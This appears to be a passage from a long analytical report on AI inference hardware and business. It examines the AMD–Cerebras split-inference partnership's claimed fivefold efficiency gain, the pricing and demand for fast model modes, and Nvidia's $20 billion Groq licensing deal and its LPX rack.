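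Coding agents fall somewhere in between. Their prompts are long, with a median input of about 96,300 tokens in the roughly 432,000 requests that Xie and colleagues collected from tools such as Claude Code and Cursor. But most of that input is usually already cached. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research* describes agent sessions as having "near-total prefix reuse". In their article on the CS-4, Xie and colleagues write that cache hits made prefill cheaper for agents but didn't change the cost of decode.

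Wafers can benefit from this reuse without Helios. Each CS-3 comes with a separate server that has 6 TB of memory for storing KV caches, so a wafer-only service doesn't have to process a conversation from scratch at every turn. If AMD and Cerebras assumed otherwise, they made the baseline look much worse than it is.

Counting only a single turn understates the gain, though, because it leaves out the opening prompt, which has to be processed once. In a session that opens with 100,000 fresh tokens and runs for 50 turns like the one in the table, prefill is about 76% of the operations, and the gain is just over threefold. The gain would be smaller if many sessions shared the same opening text, as they do when it consists largely of standard instructions and tool descriptions.

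### What the model misses

Separating the stages can help even when it saves no energy on prefill. The formula gives a gain of 1 when both machines are equally efficient, yet splitting the work among identical GPUs roughly doubled output in tests by Zhong and colleagues, because new prompts no longer interrupted answers. If wafers gained as much, the energy saving would only have to provide a factor of 2.5, which requires an f of about 0.67 when r is 0.1. A full doubling seems optimistic, since interruptions may slow the wafers' pipeline less than they slow a GPU, but this effect is the best reason to think the simple model underestimates the gain.

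Memory limits the gain. The formula assumes that wafers freed from prefill can use the time to generate more answers, which requires room for more users' caches. Sixteen CS-3s running Kimi have room for about 15 conversations of 100,000 tokens. If each conversation generates 1,000 tokens per second, the wafers finish about 15 answers of 1,000 tokens every second. At peak speed, the same wafers could process about 12 or 13 complete requests a second, including the prompts. Moving the prompts to Helios would therefore raise output by only about a fifth before memory ran out, or to about 2.4 times the original output if the wafers reach half their peak speed in practice. With 31 wafers and room for 111 conversations, the limit rises to about 4.5 times at peak speed and 9 times at half. These gains are per wafer and don't account for the power Helios draws.

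TechRadar's *Nvidia paid $20 billion for SRAM decode* raises a related objection, that Kimi is close to the least favorable model for a wafer-only system because its weights fill so many wafers. This is true, but it doesn't by itself explain a fivefold gain. Kimi's size also hurts the combined system, which generates its answers on wafers that still have to hold the entire model. TechRadar is right that results for other models would help.

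Idle machines also reduce the gain, since the ratio of GPUs to wafers is fixed at purchase. In the model, a workload with an f of 0.89 and an r of 0.1 uses about 55% of its power on the wafers and 45% on Helios. If Helios is busy only half the time but draws full power throughout, its energy per prompt doubles and the gain drops from 5 to about 3.5. This is consistent with Feldman's remark on the August call, reported by Zhitong Finance, that splitting is particularly suitable for workloads with known traffic patterns.

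### From watts to throughput

Some news coverage broadened the claim. Digital Citizen's *AMD Partners With Cerebras to Boost Helios AI Inference Efficiency* and eWeek both gave the right baseline, and eWeek also identified the figure as internal modeling. TechRadar gave the right baseline too, but it called the modeling "internal testing" and at one point turned the multiple into an absolute figure of "5 tokens per second per watt". SiliconANGLE measured the gain against "existing solutions" and quoted Julie Choi as saying, "It's a one plus one equals five X in this case." Such errors were easy to make because the original release gave the baseline only in a footnote.

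In its August results, Cerebras changed the measure, describing the AMD system as "increasing throughput by up to 5x" without mentioning power. On the call, Feldman and Bob Komin, the chief financial officer, said that each Cerebras system could generate up to five times as many tokens, and that tokens per watt would rise as a result.

A fivefold gain in tokens per wafer would mean a smaller gain per watt, because Helios also uses energy. If the wafers stop spending 80% of their time on prompts, each can write five times as many tokens. If Helios processes those prompts with a tenth of the energy the wafers would have used (r = 0.1), the gain per watt is about 3.6-fold. At the same r, a fivefold gain per watt would require about nine times as many tokens per wafer. Both figures can be five only if Helios uses almost no energy, or if the companies left its energy out.

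Cerebras's statement about its other partner, AWS, hints that the fivefold gain is per wafer rather than per watt. It expects "the same 5x throughput benefits" from the AWS service, which uses Trainium instead of Helios. The gain per wafer would be the same with any prefill machine that could keep up, but the gain per watt would depend on the machine's efficiency, and Trainium and Helios are unlikely to be equally efficient. Cerebras may also just be using "up to 5x" as a round number for both.

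According to the transcript, Feldman also said that decode accounts for most of the computing in the split system, which seems to conflict with the claim. If he meant most of the arithmetic in a request, f would be below a half and the gain below two. But he may have meant most of the energy that Helios and the wafers use together once Helios has taken over the prompts. That would fit the claim, because the wafers would still draw about 55% of the power in the fivefold case. The transcript appears to be a machine translation, so his exact words may have been different.

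### What have outsiders measured?

Independent tests cover some of each company's products, but they don't settle the claim. The most relevant one for Cerebras is a speed test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which measured 981 output tokens per second from Cerebras' Kimi K2.6 service, 6.7 times the speed of the next-fastest GPU cloud and 23 times the median (VentureBeat, 2026). The test confirms that wafers alone are very fast on the model in the footnote, but it doesn't show how many people the wafers served at that speed or how much power they drew.

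AMD's evidence comes from the MI355X, the GPU before the one in Helios. SemiAnalysis measured up to 2,687 tokens per second per GPU on Kimi K2.5 in March 2026, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. That was 67% of the Nvidia B200's result. Rack-scale Nvidia systems did 4.7 to 5.3 times as well as the MI355X, but most of the AMD setups used only four or eight GPUs and did not separate prefill from decode. Helios is designed to close that gap, so these results are a poor guide to its performance.

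SemiAnalysis has also tested the MI355X across several servers with the two stages separated, in the second version of its InferenceX benchmark (formerly InferenceMAX). That version covers Nvidia and AMD GPUs but no wafer-scale chips. Independent results for Helios may take a while, because AMD was increasing production of the racks slowly, according to a July report from SemiAnalysis.

Artificial Analysis' AA-AgentPerf comes closest to the right measurement. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* describes it as the number of active agents a system can support under realistic work. Forkast reports the results per megawatt. A system must meet targets for token speed and time to first token, and it may reuse caches and split prefill from decode. Nvidia's GB300 rack supported 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens per second each, about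 20 times as many as the older H200.

But the benchmark's strictest level requires only 180 tokens per second, with the first token arriving within 3 seconds for 95% of requests. Cerebras sells inference at several times that speed, so the benchmark would need a faster level to test the claim.

### A test that would settle it

Cerebras could test the claim by running the same requests through its existing wafer-only Kimi service and the joint service, adjusting the number of users on each until every user got, say, 1,000 tokens per second. Both services would have to meet the same limit on time to first token. Power measurements should cover the wafers, Helios, the cache servers, the network and the cooling, and last long enough to include periods of low demand.

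The choice of test requests matters as much as how power is measured. AgentX, SemiAnalysis's open-source successor to its fixed-length tests, uses coding sessions with many turns and contexts of up to a million tokens. NVIDIA describes the sessions as replays in the style of production traffic, and argues that a useful benchmark has to include cache reuse and the pauses while tools run. The fivefold figure looks most doubtful under those conditions. Testing with long, uncached prompts would show the best case. Testing with short questions that require long reasoning would show whether the joint service can produce fewer tokens per watt than wafers alone once Helios' idle power is counted.

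Cerebras would also need to publish the number of wafers and GPUs, the numerical formats, and the share of each prompt that came from the cache. With those, anyone could work out f and r and predict the gain for their own traffic. Running the same requests on Helios alone, at whatever speed it reaches, would show how much extra energy the faster answers use.

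## Who needs faster answers, and what do they pay for them?

People read a chatbot's reply at perhaps five tokens a second, so a service that writes 50 is already faster than they can follow. The joint service needs customers whose work is delayed by the model for reasons other than reading its replies. In their release, AMD and Cerebras named coding assistants and live agents. Julie Choi told SiliconANGLE that agentic coding, real-time voice and multimodal generation (producing images or audio as well as text) were driving demand. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), the August announcement of GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras, adds diagnosing ongoing outages, spotting suspicious transactions, and answering shoppers before they lose interest.

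Faster inference helps voice assistants mainly by shortening the wait before they speak, since people talk even more slowly than they read. If a support assistant has to think for 1,000 tokens before it answers, the caller waits just over a second at Ultrafast's 750 tokens per second. The wait is more than 18 seconds at 54 tokens per second, which is about Sol's standard speed if Ultrafast is 14 times faster.

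### How delays add up for an agent

Each step an agent takes depends on the result of the previous one, so the steps can't run in parallel even if the customer buys more machines, and every delay adds to the total time.

A coding agent might need 200 steps and write 500 tokens in each, for a total of 100,000 tokens. Its tools, such as software tests and file searches, might take ten minutes for the whole task, however fast the model is.

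| Model speed (tokens per second) | Writing time | Tool time | Whole task | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 22.2 minutes | 10 minutes | 32.2 minutes | 1 |
| 188 | 8.9 minutes | 10 minutes | 18.9 minutes | 1.7 |
| 375 | 4.4 minutes | 10 minutes | 14.4 minutes | 2.2 |
| 750 | 2.2 minutes | 10 minutes | 12.2 minutes | 2.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 3.2 |

A model that writes ten times as fast finishes the whole task only about 2.6 times as fast, and no increase in writing speed could make it finish more than 3.2 times as fast. Most of the benefit comes from the first increases in speed, since going from 75 to 188 tokens per second saves 13 minutes and going from 188 to 750 saves less than 7 more.

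The table leaves out the wait for the first token. One extra second per step would add 3.3 minutes to every row and reduce the gain at 750 tokens per second to 2.3. A slow prefill or network connection can cancel much of the time a fast wafer saves. OpenAI seems to have had this problem with Codex-Spark, its first model on Cerebras. According to TechInformed, the company changed its software to cut the overhead of each round trip between the user and its servers by 80%, and the time to first token by half.

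Cerebras reports that Sol Ultrafast completed GDP-Val, a benchmark of professional tasks such as legal briefs and financial models, 5.6 times as fast as the standard service, although its advertised token speed is up to 14 times as high. If the tokens did arrive 14 times as fast, writing them must have taken about 88% of the original time, compared with 69% in the coding example. As the seller, Cerebras had no reason to choose an unflattering test, yet the overall speedup was still well below 14 times.

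### The fast services of 2026

OpenAI agreed in January to buy 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing capacity, and released Codex-Spark in February. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes a smaller version of its coding model that writes more than 1,000 tokens per second. InfoQ's *OpenAI Codex-Spark Achieves Ultra-Fast Coding Speeds on Cerebras Hardware* (2026) reports a speedup of about 15 times. In exchange for the speed, users got a model that *Speed*, a page of OpenAI's coding documentation, calls "less-capable". During the preview, only ChatGPT Pro subscribers could use it, under separate usage limits.

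GPT-5.6 Sol removed that compromise in August. Cerebras (2026) says it serves the model at up to 750 tokens per second, with the same weights and numerical precision as OpenAI's standard service. But OpenAI opened the preview only to selected customers and gave no price. Cerebras also offers open models, and The Energy Mag reported that companies were trying out Kimi K2.6.

Anyone willing to accept a smaller speedup could buy one. In February, Anthropic introduced a fast mode for its Claude Opus 4.6 model that offered 2.5 times the speed at six times the standard price, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. Willison (2026), in *Claude*, noted that it still cost three times the standard price with the introductory discount.

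The premium has since fallen. Anthropic's *Fast mode* lists Opus 5 at twice its standard price, and OpenAI's *Fast mode* lists Sol at twice its standard price, too. Both companies advertise up to 2.5 times the standard speed. The table's GPT-6 Astra speeds come from *GPT-6 Astra* and *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)*, two pages by Vercel, which routes requests to many developers' models. The Opus 4.6 speeds are measurements that Xie and colleagues published in May.

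| Fast mode | Standard output price (per million tokens) | Fast output price | Price multiple | Observed speeds, standard and fast (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $25 | $150 | 6 | 40 and 70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $25 | $50 | 2 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $20 | $40 | 2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | $100 | 2 | 47 and 84 |

Input prices rise by the same multiples. Both observed speedups are about 1.8 times, well short of the promised maximum. Opus 4.6 was faster at first, at more than 100 tokens per second, but it later slowed down without getting cheaper. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* gives a firmer minimum for Sol, with a target of more than 80 tokens per second 99% of the time.

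The table omits OpenAI's first two Cerebras services because OpenAI sold Codex-Spark through a subscription and published no price for Sol Ultrafast. This leaves a gap in the evidence for the AMD deal. The fast modes offer many customers less than 2.5 times the speed at double the price, which doesn't show what those customers would pay for 14 times the speed.

### Signs of demand

Xie and colleagues report that Opus 4.6's fast mode accounted for 80% of AI spending at their firm, SemiAnalysis, in April, when that spending had peaked at a rate of $10 million a year. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, a better model but one without a fast mode, many of the firm's engineers refused to switch from the faster Opus 4.6.

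This is one unusual firm with a professional interest in fast chips. The 80% also overstates how often its staff chose speed, because fast tokens cost six times as much. If the rest of the money went on the standard version of the same model, fast mode produced only about 40% of the tokens. Still, a lot of people were paying a very high premium for a service that had become less than twice as fast.

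Cerebras reported that second-quarter revenue from its cloud and other services rose 281% from a year earlier. It signed new agreements with Cognition and Lovable, which both make AI coding tools, so coding does seem to be a real source of business. Another customer, the security company CrowdStrike, wants language models to inspect network traffic as it passes, and a slow model would delay that traffic.

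Cerebras' $25.4 billion backlog is limited evidence of broad demand, because its contract with OpenAI alone is worth more than $20 billion. Most of the backlog therefore probably reflects one customer's judgment. OpenAI is still finding out who wants the speed, and describes the Ultrafast preview as a way to learn where speed "makes the biggest difference". Its early customers include the trading firm Jane Street, whose John Crepezzi praised the effect on developers' concentration. His testimonial appeared in a launch announcement, however, and is little evidence of how much Jane Street would buy at full price.

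### When nobody is waiting

Much AI work is done with no one waiting for each answer. A company that wants a million documents classified by morning doesn't care whether each one takes two seconds or twenty. Anthropic charges half its standard price for such batch jobs. A million output tokens from Opus 5 cost $12.50 in a batch, $25 at the standard price and $50 in fast mode. Anthropic can offer the discount because customers who can wait let it fill large batches. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* advises against fast mode for large data-processing jobs, partly because such jobs often don't need the speed.

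Some people who use agents also have little need for faster answers, which is awkward for Cerebras because agents save the most time from a faster model. According to The Decoder, Anthropic recommended its standard mode for long autonomous runs and reserved fast mode for tasks like live debugging. A user who leaves an agent running overnight may not benefit if it finishes sooner.

In the coding example, the agent's 100,000 output tokens cost $2 at the prices in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*. The agent also rereads its own history at every step, which averages about 50,000 tokens even if the tools return nothing. Over 200 steps, that adds 10 million input tokens, which cost $4 at OpenAI's discounted price for cached input. Fast mode would double the bill from about $6 to $12 and, at the full 2.5 times the speed, save 13 minutes. If the programmer sits idle while waiting, the extra $6 is worth paying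 if their time costs more than about $27 an hour. At six times the standard price, as with Opus 4.6, the threshold would be $135. If the programmer does other work in the meantime, even the cheaper fast mode may be a waste of money.

A person also has to check the work of many agents. If a reviewer needs half an hour to read the finished code, a model ten times as fast cuts the total from 62 minutes to 42, making the job less than 1.5 times as fast. Slow tools also limit the speedup. If testing takes an hour instead of ten minutes, the job is only about 1.3 times as fast, even without the review.

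OpenAI has also shortened tasks by making the model more efficient. It reports that GPT-6 Astra completes computer-use tasks in about 40 minutes, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a bigger improvement than the coding agent would get from a fast mode running at 2.5 times the speed. The two kinds of improvement can be combined, but a faster chip saves less time when the model needs fewer steps.

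### Faster GPUs

The speed gap between wafer-scale chips and GPUs looked very large in June, when OpenAI said it would offer Sol at 750 tokens per second. *The Sol Also Rises*, by mtslive, compared this with about 100 for the fast mode in OpenAI's coding tool and 150 for Claude Opus 4.8's fast mode. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) claimed that Sol was five times as fast as Opus 4.8's fast mode and eleven times as fast as Anthropic's larger Claude Fable 5.

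The speed gap between Cerebras and GPUs narrowed quickly. On 1 October, OpenAI released an Ultrafast version of GPT-6 Astra, its newer and stronger model, running on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Harris (2026), who writes for Nvidia, says in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that it is up to eight times as fast as standard Astra. Harris doesn't give a figure in tokens per second, but Vercel lists standard Astra at 47, and eight times that is about 375. That is half of Sol's speed on Cerebras and nearly four times the 100 tokens per second that Xie and colleagues thought realistic for Blackwell on the largest models. Astra may be smaller than the models they had in mind, and its actual speed may often be below the maximum. Even so, Feldman's statement in August that GPUs can't compete in the fast end of the market was looking out of date within two months.

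Much of the improvement came from software. OpenAI used its own models to rewrite the programs that run on the GPUs, which can shorten the delays between steps. Newer hardware also helps most at high speeds. In SemiAnalysis' benchmark, Xie and colleagues found that Nvidia's GB300 rack had 20 times the throughput of the older H100 at 40 tokens per second per user, and 100 times at 120.

Increasing the speed from 375 to 750 tokens per second cuts the wait for the coding agent from 14.4 minutes to 12.2, and few people would pay much to save those two minutes. The wafer's speed is more worth paying for in a voice assistant that has to reason before every spoken sentence, because a caller notices the difference between one second of silence and nearly three.

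Two equally fast services can cost different amounts to run, though. GPUs usually reach high speeds by serving very few people at once, and Nvidia and OpenAI haven't said how many users share the GPUs running Astra Ultrafast. If the number is small, a Cerebras wafer could still offer the same speed for less with AMD's Helios processing the prompts. The joint service would then have to win customers on price.

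## How does the deal compare with Nvidia's $20 billion arrangement with Groq?

Nvidia moved into very fast inference seven months before AMD did, paying about $20 billion in its deal with Groq. Usami and colleagues compared this startup's GroqRack with an A100. Groq's chips, called language processing units (LPUs), keep a model in SRAM, as Cerebras' wafers do, but Groq spreads the model over hundreds of ordinary-sized chips.

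### What Nvidia bought

On 24 December 2025, Groq announced that it had given Nvidia a non-exclusive license to its inference technology. Groq's founder Jonathan Ross, president Sunny Madra and other staff would join Nvidia to develop the technology. Groq would stay independent under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and would keep running GroqCloud, its online inference service. Groq did not give a price for the deal in the announcement.

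The $20 billion figure came from a CNBC report that Nvidia had agreed to acquire Groq for that sum in cash. Neither company commented on the report at the time, according to Yahoo Finance's *Nvidia expands AI empire with Groq licensing deal, poaching startup's top execs*. Nvidia gave its own numbers in its annual filing two months later. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) lists $13.0 billion paid at closing and $4.0 billion due within a year. By 26 July 2026, Nvidia had paid all but $986 million of it.

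The $20 billion figure is about right for the total, though some of it was stock. 金融界's *Groq遭起诉* (2026), a Chinese summary of reports by CNBC and the Financial Times, describes how a shareholder complaint against Groq divides the money. According to the complaint, Groq's shareholders shared $17 billion, and the employees who moved to Nvidia received $3 billion in restricted Nvidia stock.

Investors valued Groq at $6.9 billion three months before the Nvidia deal, according to Yahoo Finance's *Nvidia Absorbs Another Rival for $20B, Boosting Decentralized AI*. The license fee alone was about two and a half times that, and Groq kept its cloud business.

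In its accounts, Nvidia attributed about 85% of the price to something other than Groq's existing technology. It recorded $2.5 billion as developed technology and $14.4 billion as goodwill, which is the part of a purchase price that accountants can't assign to any separate asset. Goodwill includes the value of a skilled team and of whatever the buyer hopes to build with it.

### Was it really a license?

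US accounting rules allow a company to record new goodwill only when it acquires a business, so Nvidia treated the deal as an acquisition in its books while calling it a license everywhere else. The label matters more in merger law, which uses different tests. Companies normally have to notify the government of a large acquisition and wait for a review before completing it, but a non-exclusive license generally doesn't require this.

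US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) called the deal a "reverse acquihire" in a letter to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In such a deal, a large company hires a startup's key people and licenses its technology instead of buying the company. The senators argued that Nvidia had acquired Groq "in all but name". Other companies can still license the LPU, but the senators expect the license to lose value because the people who would have improved the design now work for Nvidia. They also cited a report that OpenAI had been considering Groq's chips until the Nvidia deal ended the talks.

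The argument about the engineers is persuasive. The OpenAI example is weaker evidence of harm to competition, because OpenAI found another alternative to Nvidia the following month, when it signed its 750-megawatt contract with Cerebras.

The Justice Department opened an investigation soon after the announcement and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) relays a New York Times account citing two people familiar with the matter. The department could fine Nvidia but probably won't try to undo the deal. An Nvidia spokesperson called the Groq story an example of the American system rewarding entrepreneurs.

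In October, two former Groq engineers who are shareholders sued the company's directors and a former officer in Delaware. They allege that the board handed over the technology and staff without a shareholder vote or a proper attempt to get the best price (Law360, *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'*). They also object to the tax bill, since a license fee counts as income for Groq. According to the Korean news report *엔비디아 '그록 우회 인수' 소송전* (권, 2026), about 150 to 200 engineers moved to Nvidia, and Groq says the suit has no basis.

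Groq, which invented the LPU, now plans to install Nvidia's version of the technology, according to *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* (Downing, 2026).

### The Groq 3 LPX

Nvidia unveiled the resulting product, the Groq 3 LPX, on 16 March 2026, less than three months after the deal. Designing a chip takes longer than that, so Groq must have done much of the work beforehand. Samsung makes the chip on a 4-nanometer process, according to 3DTested (2026).

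Each LPU has 500 MB of SRAM and reads it at 150 TB a second. A Rubin GPU reads its HBM about a seventh as fast but has nearly 600 times as much memory. An LPX rack therefore needs many LPUs. Newsom's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* lists 256, in 32 trays of eight, with a total of 128 GB of SRAM and about 40,000 TB a second of bandwidth. A three-wafer Cerebras CS-4 has roughly the same amount of SRAM and a bit more than three times the bandwidth. The rack also has 12 TB of ordinary DDR5 memory, which is far too slow to read for every token.

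When a model is split among 256 chips, those sharing the work of one layer have to combine their results before the next layer can start. At high speeds, the delays can exceed the time saved by sharing the work. Cerebras reduces the problem by keeping each layer on one piece of silicon. Groq uses its compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions for the chips. According to NVIDIA, the compiler schedules the whole run in advance, down to the clock cycle, including when each piece of data crosses each link, so the chips don't have to request access to a link or wait for one to be free. They also send results in 320-byte pieces as soon as each piece is ready, so much of the communication happens during the computation.

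The approach works well on at least one model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, which has 31 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis measured a median speed of 3,431 tokens per second with a 100,000-token prompt and 3,382 with a 10,000-token prompt. NVIDIA says this is four times as fast as the nearest alternative platform.

At 3,431 tokens per second, each token takes about 290 microseconds. The rack could read Gemma's weights in less than 2 microseconds, even at 2 bytes per weight. As with Cerebras' wafers, most of that time is spent on something other than reading weights, which is why Nvidia emphasizes scheduling so much.

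However, Gemma fits easily in one rack, so the speed test is weak evidence of how a model the size of Kimi K2.6 would perform. Kimi's weights would take at least four LPX racks at 4 bits per weight, or eight at 8 bits. For very large models, Nvidia offers only a projection based on a hypothetical 2-trillion-parameter version of GPT-OSS-120B. The speed test also doesn't show how many users the rack could serve at once or how much power it drew.

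According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin With Groq’s LPX to Break Into Inference*, Nvidia promises 35 times the inference throughput per megawatt from LPX and Rubin together, while AMD and Cerebras claim a fivefold gain. This doesn't make Nvidia's pair seven times as good as AMD's. The fivefold figure compares Helios and wafers with wafers alone, a baseline Nvidia would not have used. GPUs also lose so much throughput at high speeds that a supplier can get a very large multiple over a GPU system by choosing a fast enough target.

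Nvidia announced on 24 August that LPX was in full production and that the cloud company Nebius would be the first to adopt it. "Full production" refers to manufacturing, and Nvidia presented Nebius' service as still to come. In December, Nvidia also proposed using the rack for error correction in quantum computers, another task in which tiny delays matter (NVIDIA, 2026).

### How Nvidia's racks share the work

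NVIDIA describes three ways to combine LPX with Vera Rubin NVL72, its rack of 72 Rubin GPUs.

One way to use Nvidia's LPX racks is to split the work as AMD and Cerebras do, with the LPUs handling all of decode. Another is speculative decoding, in which a small model on the LPUs guesses the next tokens and the full model on the GPUs checks them. Only the guesses and corrections cross between the racks, and the full model doesn't have to fit in the LPUs' SRAM.

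The remaining option, which Nvidia has promoted most, splits decode itself between GPUs and LPUs. Nvidia's product page describes them as "jointly computing every layer".

#### Splitting every layer

Each layer of a language model has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts make up the feed-forward part and contain most of the model's weights.

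The two parts need different kinds of memory. The experts' weights stay the same size however many people use the service, but every new token requires reading some of them quickly. The KV cache grows with each user and each token, so it needs memory with more capacity. Nvidia puts the experts in the LPUs' SRAM and leaves the cache in the GPUs' HBM.

For each new token, every layer then works like this:

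1. The GPUs compute the token's key and value, add them to the cache, and run attention over the whole conversation.
2. The GPUs send the resulting row of numbers to the LPX rack (about 14 kilobytes for Kimi K2.6).
3. The LPUs run the row through the experts that the router picks.
4. The LPUs send the new row back, and the GPUs begin attention for the next layer.

Kimi has 61 layers, so this means 122 crossings between the racks for every token. Each crossing is small, and over a 1,000-token answer they add up to about 1.7 GB, a quarter of the 7 GB cache that Helios has to send to the wafers for a 100,000-token prompt. But the crossings are much more urgent, because Helios can send most of the cache while it is still processing the prompt, whereas a single user has to wait out any delay in the middle of a token.

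A delay of 5 microseconds per crossing would limit each user to about 1,600 tokens per second, as it would with wafers that leave attention to GPUs. NVIDIA doesn't give the delay for its own racks in the August post. A token passing through 16 wafers needs only 16 handovers, so keeping all of decode on the wafers (or on the LPUs) looks better for the highest speed.

Newer models reduce the penalty. NVIDIA says the data crosses once per "full-attention layer", which suggests that the LPUs can handle layers with less compute-intensive attention. Kimi K3 has full attention in only 24 of its 93 layers, so it would need about 48 crossings.

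#### More room for conversations

Nvidia's method has the advantage of more memory. Sixteen wafers running Kimi K2.6 have room for about 15 conversations of 100,000 tokens. A Vera Rubin rack has nearly 21 TB of HBM, enough for more than 2,800 such conversations even with a complete copy of Kimi's weights stored for prefill.

It couldn't serve all of them quickly, because the GPUs still have to read each user's cache for every token. Suppose every user gets 1,000 tokens per second, or one per millisecond, and the GPUs spend half of each millisecond reading caches. The rack's 72 GPUs can read about 790 GB in that half millisecond, or roughly 110 caches. Alternating between two groups of users, so that the GPUs handle one while the LPUs handle the other, might double this. Cerebras could hold about 110 of these conversations on 31 wafers. So at very high speeds, the gap in how many users each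 system can serve is much narrower than the gap in memory capacity.

Coding agents would also benefit from Nvidia's layer-by-layer method because an agent's history stays on the GPUs. It doesn't take up SRAM while a tool runs or have to cross the network again at the next turn. The keys and values for the model's own answer are also on the GPUs, so they can process the tool's output immediately.

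Cerebras says it also supports running attention on GPUs, so this method is possible with its wafer. But AMD and Cerebras didn't announce it for their joint service, and it would be harder for two companies to get right. When the cache is transferred once per turn, each company can develop its machine more or less separately. With 122 exchanges per token, a small delay on either side slows every user.

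### Nvidia's canceled prefill chip

Nvidia had earlier planned a specialized chip for the other stage, prefill. In September 2025, it announced Rubin CPX, a GPU due at the end of 2026. Lockwood's *Rubin CPX* lists 128 GB of GDDR7, the memory found in gaming graphics cards, instead of HBM. The chip was to perform up to 30 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, 20% more than the standard Rubin GPU, and have extra circuits for attention.

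The reasoning was sound because prefill is limited by arithmetic speed, and slower memory was also the better choice for long prompts in simulations by Forys and colleagues. Ordinary Rubin GPUs, which have HBM, would have handled decode.

Nvidia's March 2026 presentation included LPX but not CPX. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026) noted that the slides listed Groq's chips instead. Reports differ on what happened to CPX. CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU Into New Data* (2026) reports that the CPX rack was on hold "at least for now", and Zuhair, in *NVIDIA’s Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap, Replaced by Groq LPUs*, expects the idea to return in 2028 with Nvidia's Feynman generation. Lockwood describes CPX as canceled. According to ServeTheHome, Nvidia representatives told reporters who asked about CPX that the company was concentrating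 on using LPUs to improve decode.

CPX, a cheaper prefill chip, lowers the cost of long prompts but leaves decode on the same GPUs, so users get their tokens no faster once the answer starts. StorageReview had also doubted that CPX offered much beyond a regular Rubin GPU. LPX, by contrast, lets Nvidia sell token speeds that its GPUs couldn't easily reach.

Tom's Hardware calls the AMD and Cerebras design essentially the same idea as CPX, but with the specialized hardware handling decode instead of prefill. LPX is a closer match. By July, both AMD and Nvidia were using general-purpose GPUs for prefill and an SRAM machine for some or all of decode, and neither offered a cheap prefill chip.

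### Buying and partnering compared

| | Nvidia and Groq | AMD and Cerebras |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the deal | Non-exclusive license and hiring | Technical partnership |
| Known payments | Nvidia: about $17 billion for the license, about $3 billion in stock for staff | Cerebras buys Helios racks at an undisclosed price |
| Control of the decode hardware | Nvidia | Cerebras |
| Work on the decode hardware | All of decode, the feed-forward layers, or guesses for the GPUs to check | All of decode |
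| How customers get it | Cloud operators buy racks | Initially through Cerebras Cloud |
| Time from announcement | Eight months to full production | Four months to the deployment Cerebras described in November |

#### Cost

A $20 billion deal would have been a much larger burden for AMD than for Nvidia. Nvidia made $59.7 billion in profit in the quarter to July 2026, so $20 billion was about one month's profit. AMD made $2.3 billion in its second quarter, so $20 billion would have been more than two years' profit at that rate.

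Buying Cerebras would also have been expensive. Investors valued it at about $23 billion in February, before it went public, according to IEEE ComSoc's *AWS to deploy AI inference chips from Cerebras in its data centers*. AMD would also have taken on Cerebras' losses and its commitments to build a lot of data center capacity. Under the partnership, the known payments go from Cerebras to AMD.

#### Control of the design

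Nvidia can now design the next LPU together with the next GPU. It has already planned successors called the LP35 and LP40. If customers want more memory per chip or a faster link to the GPUs, Nvidia can change both the LPU and the GPU.

AMD can change only Helios, while Cerebras decides how much SRAM the wafer has, how fast its external links run and when the next version arrives. Because Cerebras also has other prefill partners, a change that makes wafers work better only with Helios would be worth less to it than one that works with everyone's GPUs.

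Nvidia also coordinates the two racks with its own software, Dynamo, and its engineers control the LPU compiler. AMD depends on KV Portal, which belongs to Cerebras.

#### Exclusivity

Neither deal is formally exclusive. Groq can license the LPU to other companies, in principle even AMD. But Nvidia has many of Groq's engineers, so a rival that licensed the design would get it without most of the people who know how to improve it.

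Cerebras has made much more use of its freedom. It was already working with Amazon when it announced the AMD deal, and on 1 December it announced a partnership with Nvidia. AMD therefore has no special access to Cerebras's wafer compared with Nvidia, its largest competitor.

#### Supply and speed to market

Samsung makes Nvidia's LPUs, and they don't use HBM, which is in short supply. Nvidia can therefore add decode capacity without using up HBM it needs for GPUs. It can also sell LPX through the same channels as its other racks. AMD depends on how many wafer systems Cerebras can build and power, and much of that capacity is already committed to OpenAI.

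The partnership let AMD move quickly. Cerebras already had a working product and customers, so the remaining work was mainly to connect two existing systems. The four months in the table slightly understate the time AMD took, because the engineers must have started before the announcement. Nvidia's eight months are also an understatement, since Groq had presumably been working on the LP30 chip well before it signed the deal.

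### Did AMD get for free what Nvidia paid for?

TechRadar presented the partnership as a way for AMD to get what Nvidia had paid $20 billion for. SemiAnalysis was more cautious and called AMD's strategy "somewhat similar" to Nvidia's.

TechRadar is right about the engineering, since AMD and Nvidia can each now point to a system in which their GPUs process the prompt and a very fast SRAM-based machine generates the answer. Ownership of the wafer's design doesn't matter to a customer who only wants fast answers from a model that Cerebras hosts.

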